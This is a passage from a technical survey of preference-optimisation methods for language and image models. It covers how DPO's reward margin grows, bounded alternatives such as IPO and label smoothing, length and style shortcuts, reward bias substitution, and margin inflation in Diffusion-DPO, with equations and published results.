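If the policy ranks some training pairs wrongly, scaling up the rewards lowers the loss only up to a point, because it also makes the margins on those pairs more negative. Suppose nine pairs have a margin of 2 and a tenth has a margin of −1. The total loss is lowest when the rewards are about 1.5 times as large, and scaling them up further increases it. But if the policy ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best.

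### Why unanimous labels call for an infinite margin

The same problem appears in the theory behind DPO, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose that people always prefer output A to output B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). The formula for the best policy gives

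π(B) / π(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)] · exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If the difference in reward is infinite, the right-hand side is zero for any finite beta. Beta controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, but no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite difference in reward. The best policy therefore never produces B, even if the reference model produced it half the time.

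People rarely agree completely, but a small sample can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the correct difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.4, but there is a 51% chance that three people will all choose A. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous.

The argument treats each output separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, their updates can partly cancel, which keeps the margins finite. The argument applies most directly when the network can memorise individual pairs.

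Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the separate reward model in standard RLHF offers some protection, even though RLHF uses the same unanimous labels. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, and it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the labels best. The policy then trains on finite rewards and stays closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

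Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three possible outputs and no language model. They gave DPO one label for each pair of outputs, with the labels forming a consistent ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO moved all the probability to the top-ranked output at every strength of regularisation they tried. In the reverse case, an output that never won a comparison ended up with a probability of zero. They think this case is much more common in real data, because most outputs appear rarely or only once in a small dataset, so many of them never win a comparison.

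### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to DPO's use of log-odds. In their general objective, the policy maximises the average of some function of the preference probability, minus a weighted KL divergence. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO is equivalent to using the log-odds as that function. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. DPO's objective can therefore increase more when a near-certain preference becomes more certain than when a close one shifts, and this increase has no upper limit.

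Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Write h for the margin without beta, so that m = βh. The IPO loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ (tau) plays the same role as beta in DPO. The target comes from counting each pair twice. In the recorded order, the label is 1 and the loss pulls h towards 1/τ. In the reverse order, the label is 0 and the loss pulls h towards 0. The best compromise is halfway between them. With τ at 0.1, the target for h is 5, which makes the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one about 150 times what they were in the reference model.

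*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) restates IPO's target on the usual scale, as a reward margin of 1/2 on every pair. The table compares the push towards a wider margin under the two losses, with IPO rescaled so that both pushes start at 0.5.

| Reward margin | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push under DPO | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| Push under IPO | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |

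Beyond the target, IPO pulls the margin back, and the pull gets stronger the further the margin has overshot.

Rho objects that one target can't suit every pair. The correct margin is 0.2 if 55% of people prefer the chosen output and 4.6 if 99% do, so IPO's target is too high for the first pair and far too low for the second. Rho therefore trains a separate reward model and uses its scores to weight each pair in DPO's loss, giving close pairs more weight and obvious ones less. But when a pair has only one label, a positive weight can strengthen or weaken the push toward a wider margin but can't reduce it to zero.

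Fan and colleagues' ξ-DPO also uses a squared loss, but its margin is the difference between the two outputs' average log-probabilities per token, divided by the absolute value of their sum. This margin always lies between −1 and 1. If the averages are −1 for the chosen output and −3 for the rejected one, it is 0.5. Multiplying both averages by the same positive number leaves the margin unchanged, so scaling them can't increase it. But this also means that averages of −2 and −6 still give 0.5, even though both outputs have become less likely.

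Adding a target margin γ, as SimPO does, changes the weight from σ(−m) to σ(γ − m). This weight is still positive at every margin, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin even once the margin passes the target. With γ = 2, the weight at a margin of 4 is 0.119 instead of 0.018, so the target makes the loss push harder at wide margins.

### How the margin grows over time

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) turns these pushes into equations for the margin during training. It considers a model with only two possible outputs, one chosen and one rejected. Their probabilities add up to one, so a single number describes the whole policy. The paper also replaces separate training steps with continuous time t, measured in units that absorb the learning rate.

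For DPO, the margin without beta follows

dh/dt = β σ(−βh).

Substituting u = e^(βh) turns this into du/dt = β²u / (1 + u), which has the solution

u + log u = β²t + C,

where C depends on the starting point. When t is large, u is much larger than log u, so h is roughly (1/β) log(β²t). The margin has no upper limit, but it grows only as fast as log t. Starting from zero, reaching a reward margin of 4 takes about 21 times as long as reaching 1, and reaching 7 takes about 400 times as long.

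For IPO, the push falls in a straight line as the margin widens:

dh/dt = τ − 2τ²h.

The solution is h(t) = 1/(2τ) + [h(0) − 1/(2τ)] e^(−2τ²t), so the distance to the target shrinks exponentially.

Wrong labels change the picture for DPO. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way and that we can average over them. The correct labels push the margin up and the wrong ones push it down:

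dh/dt = (1 − ε) β σ(−βh) − ε β σ(βh).

The two pushes balance at

h = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

With a beta of 0.1 and 5% of the labels wrong, the resting point is about 29, which is a reward margin of 2.9. That margin corresponds to a preference probability of 95%, the same as the share of correct labels, so in this case the noise keeps the model's confidence accurate. If no labels are wrong, ε is zero and there is no resting point. In IPO, label noise only moves the resting point from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), and training approaches it at the same rate as without noise.

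The averaging step matters, because each pair in a fixed dataset has a label that is simply right or wrong. A network that memorises the wrong labels can keep widening every margin in the direction of its label. Label smoothing gives a firmer bound. It replaces the loss on each pair with

(1 − ε)[−log σ(m)] + ε[−log σ(−m)],

as if the label had a small chance of being wrong. Both pushes now act on every pair, so memorising the labels doesn't help, and the resting point is the same as before. The version for DPO is called cDPO.

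### What the measured margins look like

Xu and colleagues tested the equations mainly on Qwen3-8B, using correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They set both beta and τ to 0.1 and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the whole network. The table gives h, the margin without beta, at the end of training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPO, 10% of labels flipped | IPO, 10% of labels flipped |
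|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 11,600 examples, 3,000 steps | 465 | 0.4 | 44 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, 7,000 examples, 3,000 steps | 257 | 8.5 | 41 | 7.1 |
| MBPP (programming), 374 problems, 1,000 steps | 160 | 1.1 | 46 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024, 30 problems, 3,000 steps | 15 | −0.3 | 8.8 | −0.4 |

The difference between the methods also appeared in six other models, where DPO's margins ended between 204 and 629 and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. But IPO's margin often missed the value the theory predicts, which is 5 with clean labels. On MATH it reached only 0.4. The results are better evidence that IPO's margin is bounded than that it settles at the predicted value.

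The noise experiment used 500 MATH problems. The simple formula predicted margins far below the measured ones, so Xu and colleagues replaced β with a smaller effective value, β/4.4. They fitted this value to the run with clean labels and kept it fixed for the noisy runs.

| Labels flipped | Resting point with β = 0.1 | Resting point with the fitted value | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | 1,041 |
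| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The fitted predictions are close, which is good evidence for the logarithmic formula, but the measured margins are about four times wider than the labels justify. At 5% noise, an h of 114 is a reward margin of 11.4, which implies a preference probability of 99.999% on data where only 95% of the labels are right. The fitted value also changes with the dataset (it is about β/1.9 on the full MATH data), and Xu and colleagues can't yet predict it.

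The size of DPO's margins with clean labels is hard to explain by each pair's own gradient alone. On MATH, an h of 465 corresponds to a reward margin m of 46.5, where the weight σ(−m) on that gradient is below 10⁻²⁰. The margin can still grow because pairs share parameters, so an update from a pair with a narrow margin can also widen the others. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, also divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the updates shrink more slowly than the gradients. The shrinking weight therefore limits margin growth less in practice than the formula suggests.

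The exact shape of the growth is less certain. The predicted curve explained 85% of the variance in one long DPO run. In a smaller experiment with several outputs per prompt, a logarithm fitted the margin better than a straight line when there were 4 or 16 outputs, but worse when there were 8. The size of the margin also varied greatly with the random seed. Four DPO runs with otherwise identical settings had margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps.

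### Does a bounded margin make a better model?

In a model with only two outputs, making the rejected output less likely must make the chosen one more likely, so a wider margin always means a more likely chosen output. Such a model can't show probability moving to a third output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood displacement breaks the link between a wider margin and a more likely chosen output, and they don't claim to predict a model's quality from its margin. On AIME, the correlation between margin and quality was only about 0.13.

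A bounded loss has the same limitation as DPO when there is a third output. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show in their appendix that IPO has infinitely many optimal policies when the data covers only two of three outputs. For example, if τ is about 0.455, IPO's target is log 3, and policies 1 and 2 from the three-answer example both reach it exactly, although they differ in quality.

A bound could still help in practice by keeping the policy from moving too far, so Xu and colleagues tested one. Their method, TPO-S, adds label smoothing with ε at 0.05 to a SimPO-style loss. They trained three models with five random seeds each and tested them on IFEval:

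| | DPO | cDPO (DPO with smoothing) | SimPO | TPO-S (SimPO with smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 65.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.6 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 76.5 |

Smoothing clearly improved SimPO on one model, but by half a point or less on the other two. It made DPO slightly worse on all three. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference model already bounds the margin, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that DPO's margin grows without limit. They claim only that TPO-S is competitive with existing methods.

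The bound also probably had no effect. The TPO-S loss uses average log-probabilities per token, so at a margin of 29, where the loss would stop rewarding a wider one, the typical token of the rejected output would be trillions of times less likely than that of the chosen one. A usable model is unlikely to get close to that. In a separate sweep on the DeepSeek model, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.2 cut the final margin from 1,605 to 341, while accuracy on preference pairs stayed between 49% and 52%. The predicted margins were 46 and 14. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a smaller effective beta, but part of it may come from a difference in units, if the reported margins cover whole outputs rather than per-token averages.

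Some theoretical work even favours wide margins. *Mind the Gap* (2026) analyses a logistic loss with a target margin and finds that the guarantee is best when the target is close to the largest score difference the model can express. That difference is practically unlimited for a modern language model, so the paper recommends setting the target as high as stable training allows. This conclusion applies to how well the model ranks outputs, not to the quality of what it generates.

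The best evidence for limiting the margin concerns overconfidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions about 22,000 factual questions. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many as the base models. That comparison covers all of the tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. But Huang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B for several epochs with DPO and with a version that caps the margin, using a cap that varies with entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty). The cap cut confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850 errors, without hurting performance on the general reasoning benchmarks they used. Some of those 850 answers may still be wrong but fall below the 95%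 threshold, so we can't tell from this figure how many became correct.

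## Can the margin widen because the model has learned length or style?

A loss function can limit how wide the margin becomes, but it doesn't determine which feature of the outputs widens it. If the chosen outputs in a dataset tend to be longer than the rejected ones, or contain more bullet points, a model can lower its loss by making long or bulleted outputs more likely in general, even if its answers don't get any better.

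Suppose that one output in every pair is 100 tokens longer than the other, and that the longer one is the chosen output in 70% of pairs. A model that has learned only length gives those pairs a margin of s and the remaining 30% a margin of −s. Its average loss is

−0.7 log σ(s) − 0.3 log σ(−s),

which is lowest when s = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss has then fallen from 0.693 to 0.611, the average margin has risen from 0 to 0.34, and reward accuracy is 70%. Held-out pairs from the same source give the same figures, because the longer output wins just as often there. A held-out test can expose memorisation, but not a shortcut that works equally well on the held-out pairs.

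The model's own writing shifts much further towards long answers than one would expect from the 70% figure. With a beta of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the longer output against the shorter one by about 4,800, so a model that used to write long and short answers equally often would now almost always write long ones. As with wrong labels, a network that memorises the exceptions can keep widening the margin on the other pairs.

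Length is not pure noise, though. A more detailed answer is sometimes a better one, so part of the 70% may reflect real quality.

### When the label follows the source

Style can separate the pairs even more cleanly than length. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built preference pairs from the answers of two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one version of the dataset, a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and about 70% of its choices came from Gemma. The other version used the same pairs but always labelled Gemma's answer as chosen, because Gemma was considered the stronger model. Any feature of style that distinguishes Gemma's answers from Mistral's then predicts the label. For example, Gemma used more emojis, and this carried over into the trained models' outputs.

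The table shows two models before and after DPO training on each version. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report win rates, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| | Llama 2 7B, before | Reward model's labels | Gemma always chosen | Llama 3.2 1B, before | Reward model's labels | Gemma always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 12.6 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
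| AlpacaEval, raw | 10.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| MT-Bench | 5.41 | 5.52 | 5.24 | 4.66 | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Arena-Hard | 8.9 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 14.9 |

With Gemma always chosen, each model ended below its starting point on three of the four measures. The texts were identical in both versions, so the labels must account for the difference. Style may not be the whole reason, though, because the reward model scored Gemma's answer below the other one in about 30% of the pairs.

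Huang and Goyal then asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between each trained model's answers and the answers it gave before training. They measured the share of these differences that were improvements in a relevant feature, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than changes in something like tone. The share was 29% with the reward model's labels and 19% with the fixed ones for Llama 2, and 34% and 23% for Llama 3.2. The corresponding shares in the training pairs were 40% and 36%, less than four points apart, so a small difference in the data went with a larger difference in what the models learned.

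### Length in models trained with DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied length directly in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. According to Rafailov and colleagues' summary, DPO amplified the preference for long answers in the data, and outputs kept getting longer throughout training, even after the win rate stopped improving.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit reward and length on data like the training data, but a substantial one on the trained model's own outputs. A developer who checked the stored preference pairs for length bias could therefore have found little of it.

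Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, α (alpha) times the length of the output, before deriving the loss. If the chosen output has L₊ tokens and the rejected one L₋, the loss becomes

−log σ(m + α(L₊ − L₋)).

The extra term lowers the loss when the chosen output is longer. It accounts for the part of the preference that length can explain, which leaves less for the policy to learn. In the 70% example, an α of 0.0085 makes the term +0.85 when the chosen output is longer and −0.85 when it is shorter. At the start of training, each pair with a longer chosen output therefore has a weight of 0.3, and each pair with a shorter one has a weight of 0.7. Because there are 70 of the former for every 30 of the latter, the pushes towards longer and shorter outputs cancel, and a model that tracks only length cannot lower the average loss by changing.

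The penalty shortened outputs, but in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the model's own outputs. The penalty may also have reduced quality. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a beta of 0.05, GPT-4 preferred the unpenalised model's output to the dataset's chosen summary about 56% of the time. This fell to about 45% and 44% with the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, and GPT-4 may favour longer summaries, which could explain some of the drop. Changes at other values of beta, and on a second dataset, were within the noise.

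Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. They had each trained model answer held-out prompts and fitted a straight line through the origin:

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = b · length(y) + error.

The left-hand side is the implicit reward without beta, and b is the slope. Rafailov and colleagues then compared R², the share of the variation in this reward that length accounts for. It was much higher for the model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and it was also higher when training kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features, such as length, when its capacity is limited or it must stay close to the reference model.

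However, this test would show some correlation even if the model had no preference for long answers. An output's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and on text that the policy writes, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so longer outputs tend to have larger log-ratios. The same applies to Park and colleagues' figures of 19% to 37%. The difference between small and large models is therefore more informative than any single R², although it could also partly reflect how far each model had moved from its reference model.

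Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the length penalty. It did better once they corrected win rates for length, but the penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. At some KL divergences, the penalised model did worse than the model trained with ordinary DPO. If length had been the only shortcut, the penalty should have removed most of the problem.

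### What dividing by length corrects

SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, deals with length in a different way. To see what the averaging does, take a chosen output of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, each counting the special token that ends the answer. Consider two changes to the model that have nothing to do with the content of either output:

| Change to the model | Change in DPO margin (beta 0.1) | Change in SimPO margin (beta 2) |
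|---|---|---|
| The log-probability of every token rises by 0.05 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The chance of stopping after each token halves, from 1% to 0.5% | +0.050 | +0.007 |

In the first row, DPO adds the increases, so the longer output gains twice as much as the shorter. SimPO averages them, so both outputs gain the same amount and the margin does not change.

In the second row, the model's average answer grows from 100 tokens to 200. The stop token becomes half as likely, and every other token becomes slightly more likely. Under DPO, the margin widens because the longer output contains more of the tokens that became more likely. Under SimPO, it widens because the longer output averages the stop token's drop in log-probability over more tokens. The increase under SimPO looks small mainly because its margin is on a smaller scale at these settings. Relative to that scale, the reward for not stopping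 is about as strong as under DPO.

SimPO's division by length corrects for an arithmetic advantage of long outputs, but it doesn't remove annotators' preference for them from the data. If long answers usually win and usually contain headings and lists, SimPO can still widen the margin by making headings and lists more likely.

### Choosing pairs with fewer irrelevant differences

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can choose pairs that offer fewer shortcuts. Huang and Goyal propose a score for this, the Distance Calibrated Reward Margin (DCRM). Despite its name, it uses the score gap from an outside reward model, not DPO's reward margin:

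DCRM = (σ(score gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability distance + 1).

The edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one output into the other. The probability distance is the absolute difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same score gap, but one has distances of 100 and 20 and the other has distances of 500 and 200, the first scores nearly six times as high. The score gap is meant to measure the differences worth learning, and the distances are meant to measure all the differences, including length and style.

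Across datasets built in various ways, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate after training. The correlation was 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the probability distance. DCRM combines these three measures, but its correlation with the gain is only slightly stronger than that of the probability distance alone.

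Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to select pairs. For each prompt, they picked the pair of answers with the highest DCRM instead of the usual pair, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Source of the answers | Llama 2 7B, usual pairs | Llama 2 7B, DCRM pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, usual pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, DCRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
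| The model itself | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Mistral | 15.5 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemma and Mistral | 14.1 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The comparison in the last row, where the gains look largest, isn't quite fair, because the usual pairs used one answer from each model while DCRM could choose among several. The best results for Llama 2 came from its own answers, where DCRM made no difference. Two answers from one model already share most of their style, so there was little to filter out. In that setting, dropping the edit distance from the formula raised the win rate to 24.0, though results on the other benchmarks fell. Dropping the score gap cut the win rate to 14.8.

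DCRM favours pairs of similar outputs, but some kinds of similarity cause likelihood displacement, although edit distance did not predict it in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A developer who selects pairs only for small differences may reduce the margin inflation that comes from length or style but add inflation that comes from displacement.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Over-optimisation continued under the length penalty, possibly because training can shift a model towards other features when extra length no longer raises the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly correlated with quality. If a correction removes one of them from the reward, the model can still gain reward through the others.

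They demonstrated it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than DPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a separate reward model and subtracted λ (lambda) points from its score for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
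| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated in its answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave out hedges such as "I'm not certain", and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

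The fall in accuracy is more striking than the rise in confidence, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The penalty might have damaged the model's answers in some other way. Accuracy at the strongest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers only one model, one reward model and one dataset.

A mathematical example shows why checks on stored outputs can miss such a failure. Suppose that every answer has three features, length, confidence and quality, and that only quality matters. The faulty reward is the sum of all three, and a correction removes length. Suppose also that the features of the reference model's answers are normally distributed, each with variance 1. The best policy then shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes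 average quality by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the reference model's answers. Average confidence changes by the same formula, using the correlation between length and confidence.

With beta at 1, four reference models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
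|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | improvement, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward and its correction are the same in all four cases. On one fixed set of answers, every ranking and every score is therefore the same too, even for an evaluator who knows the true quality of each answer. Only the answers that the trained policies write reveal the difference. (The definition of substitution counts a shift in either direction. Confidence falls in this example, but would rise if longer answers were less confident.)

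Lamparth and colleagues extend the argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the faulty reward, which works because a DPO policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward. Their proof covers both corrections applied to the implicit reward after training and checks whose result doesn't change when the same constant is added to every reward for a prompt. The reward margin on stored pairs is such a check, since the constant cancels. They expect the same conclusion for methods that change the loss itself, such as SimPO and the penalty from Park and colleagues, but haven't proved it.

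They also tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When all answers to AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. However, reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers, the win rate fell for two of the five and rose for two.

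Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another, though this does not prove that the methods fail. Twelve reported better outputs but did not track enough other features to rule out a replacement.

### Answers that ignore the picture

A model that answers questions about pictures can learn to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by the text alone. Suppose a dataset's rejected answers are correct descriptions with a false detail added. The chosen answer might be "a red bus" and the rejected one "a red bus and a cyclist". The model can separate such pairs by favouring answers that mention fewer objects, whatever the picture shows. The margin then widens, even on held-out pairs, but the model gets no better at recognising a cyclist.

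Replacing the picture reveals the shortcut. If the new picture does contain a cyclist, the longer answer becomes the better one and the margin should turn negative, but a model that relies on the text will keep it positive. Ordinary DPO training does little to prevent this reliance on the text, because each picture comes with its answers ranked in only one order.

One remedy, used in mDPO, a multimodal variant of DPO, is to add comparisons that keep the answer fixed and change the picture. The model must then give "a red bus" a higher implicit reward with the right picture than with a wrong or damaged one. Because the words are identical on both sides, a preference for certain words no longer separates them. However, the normalising constant in DPO's derivation doesn't fully cancel, because it depends on the prompt and the two prompts contain different pictures.

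## What happens to the margin in image generators?

Like a language model, an image generator can widen its margin by getting worse at both outputs in a pair. But the margin needs a different formula, because most image generators can't easily compute the probability of an image.

Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to images, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to hide the image completely, and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Preference optimisation uses the network's prediction error in place of log-probability, treating a smaller error as a higher probability.

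### From denoising error to a margin

A diffusion model can reach the same image along many denoising paths. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), computing an image's exact likelihood requires solving a differential equation, which takes a lot of computation. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) avoids this by working with paths instead of finished images. The probability of a path is a product with one factor per denoising step. According to *Linear-DPO* (2026), the true paths behind a stored image are unknown, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes paths made by adding noise to the image.

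Each step is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on a value that the network predicts, so its log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error. Write e₊ and e₋ for the policy's squared errors on the noised chosen and rejected images, and e₊⁰ and e₋⁰ for the reference model's. The margin is the reduction in error on the chosen image minus the reduction on the rejected one:

m = B [(e₊⁰ − e₊) − (e₋⁰ − e₋)],

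and the loss is again −log σ(m). As *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) writes the loss, the multiplier B combines beta with the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. Other papers fold all of this into beta, so their values of beta can differ by factors of thousands.

Diffusion-DPO computes this margin at one random noise level at a time and averages the losses, whereas the original objective averages the margin over the whole path and then computes the loss. If the margin is 4 at half of the noise levels and −2 at the other half, the average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 1.07. Because −log σ is convex, the average of the losses is never less than the loss of the average margin, so Diffusion-DPO minimises an upper bound on the path-based loss.

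### Why the error margin inflates easily

A squared error can't fall below zero. In practice its floor is usually higher, because a noisy image rarely reveals exactly which part of it is noise. The error on the rejected image can rise without limit. Suppose that the reference model has an error of 0.10 on both images:

| | Error on chosen | Error on rejected | Margin before multiplying by B |
|---|---|---|---|
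| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Policy D | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Policy C removes four fifths of its error on the chosen image. Policy D has become worse at reconstructing both images. With B at 50, both policies have a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. If the lowest achievable error on the chosen image were 0.08, policy C could not exist, and any margin above 0.02 before multiplying by B would have to come from a larger error on the rejected image. Language models have a similar asymmetry, since a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit.

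The gradients add to the problem because the gradient of a squared error with respect to the network's output is proportional to the residual, the predicted noise minus the true noise. The gradient that raises the rejected image's error therefore gets stronger as that error grows, until the weight σ(−m) shrinks toward zero, while the gradient that lowers the chosen image's error gets weaker as that error falls.

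Du, Gong and colleagues (*Reg-DPO*, 2025) describe the same failure in video generation. They argue that both errors are especially likely to rise for outputs with many dimensions, such as video. They found that training often collapsed and produced videos with grid-like blurring.

### Both errors rise in Stable Diffusion

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps and plotted its errors on the chosen and rejected images. The margin widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and sample images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts as training went on. The error on the chosen images also drifted upwards under DMPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO, but not under DSPO, another variant, which gives the chosen image more weight as training proceeds.

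In a longer run, two automatic quality scores rose early and then levelled off or declined. A rising error on the chosen images therefore does not prove harm, just as a falling likelihood does not in a language model.

Their remedy, SDPO, scales down the gradient of the rejected image when it would make the chosen image worse. Let g₊ and g₋ now be the gradients of the two errors, and let λ (lambda) be the weight on the rejected one. After a small step of size η (eta), the error on the chosen image changes by approximately

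−η(‖g₊‖² − λ g₊·g₋).

If the inner product is zero or negative, any λ is safe. Otherwise the error doesn't rise, to first order, as long as

λ ≤ ‖g₊‖² / (g₊·g₋).

When λ is 1, this is Yuan and colleagues' condition for language models. In the earlier numerical example, where ‖g₊‖² was 1 and the inner product was 1.5, λ can be at most 2/3. At that value the chosen output stays the same and the rejected one still gets worse, so the gap widens by 1.17 units per step instead of 2.

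Computing these gradients for every parameter is slow, so Fu and colleagues use the residuals in the network's output instead, which makes the guarantee approximate even to first order. They also multiply the limit by 1 − μ, where μ (mu) is a safety factor between 0 and 1, and never let λ exceed 1. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the shortcut gave almost the same scores as the full calculation and cut the time for a training step from 314 seconds to 184.

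The residuals also suggest that the two images interfere most at high noise levels. Fu and colleagues add the same noise to both images in a pair, so at these levels the two inputs are nearly identical and their residuals should point in nearly the same direction. For policy D, the rejected residual is 1.29 times as long as the chosen one. If the residuals are treated as the gradients, an ordinary step would make the chosen image worse whenever the angle between the two residuals is below about 39 degrees.

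### Does protecting the chosen image improve the pictures?

With SDPO, the error fell on both images, and it fell more on the chosen one. Fu and colleagues then scored images from several models. HPS V2 and ImageReward are scoring models that estimate human preferences, and GenEval tests whether an image contains the objects requested in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected images.

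| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-DPO with SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPS V2 | 0.270 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.283 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −0.05 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, HPS V2 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.294 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPS V2 | 0.289 | – | 0.247 | 0.299 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward | 0.99 | – | −0.78 | 1.11 |
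| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | – | 0.23 | 0.71 |

FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion parameters, shows the clearest damage. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO cut its GenEval score by almost two thirds. A learning rate 100 times lower prevented the collapse but left the model practically unchanged. Fu and colleagues report no results for learning rates in between, so a better-tuned run might have done well without SDPO.

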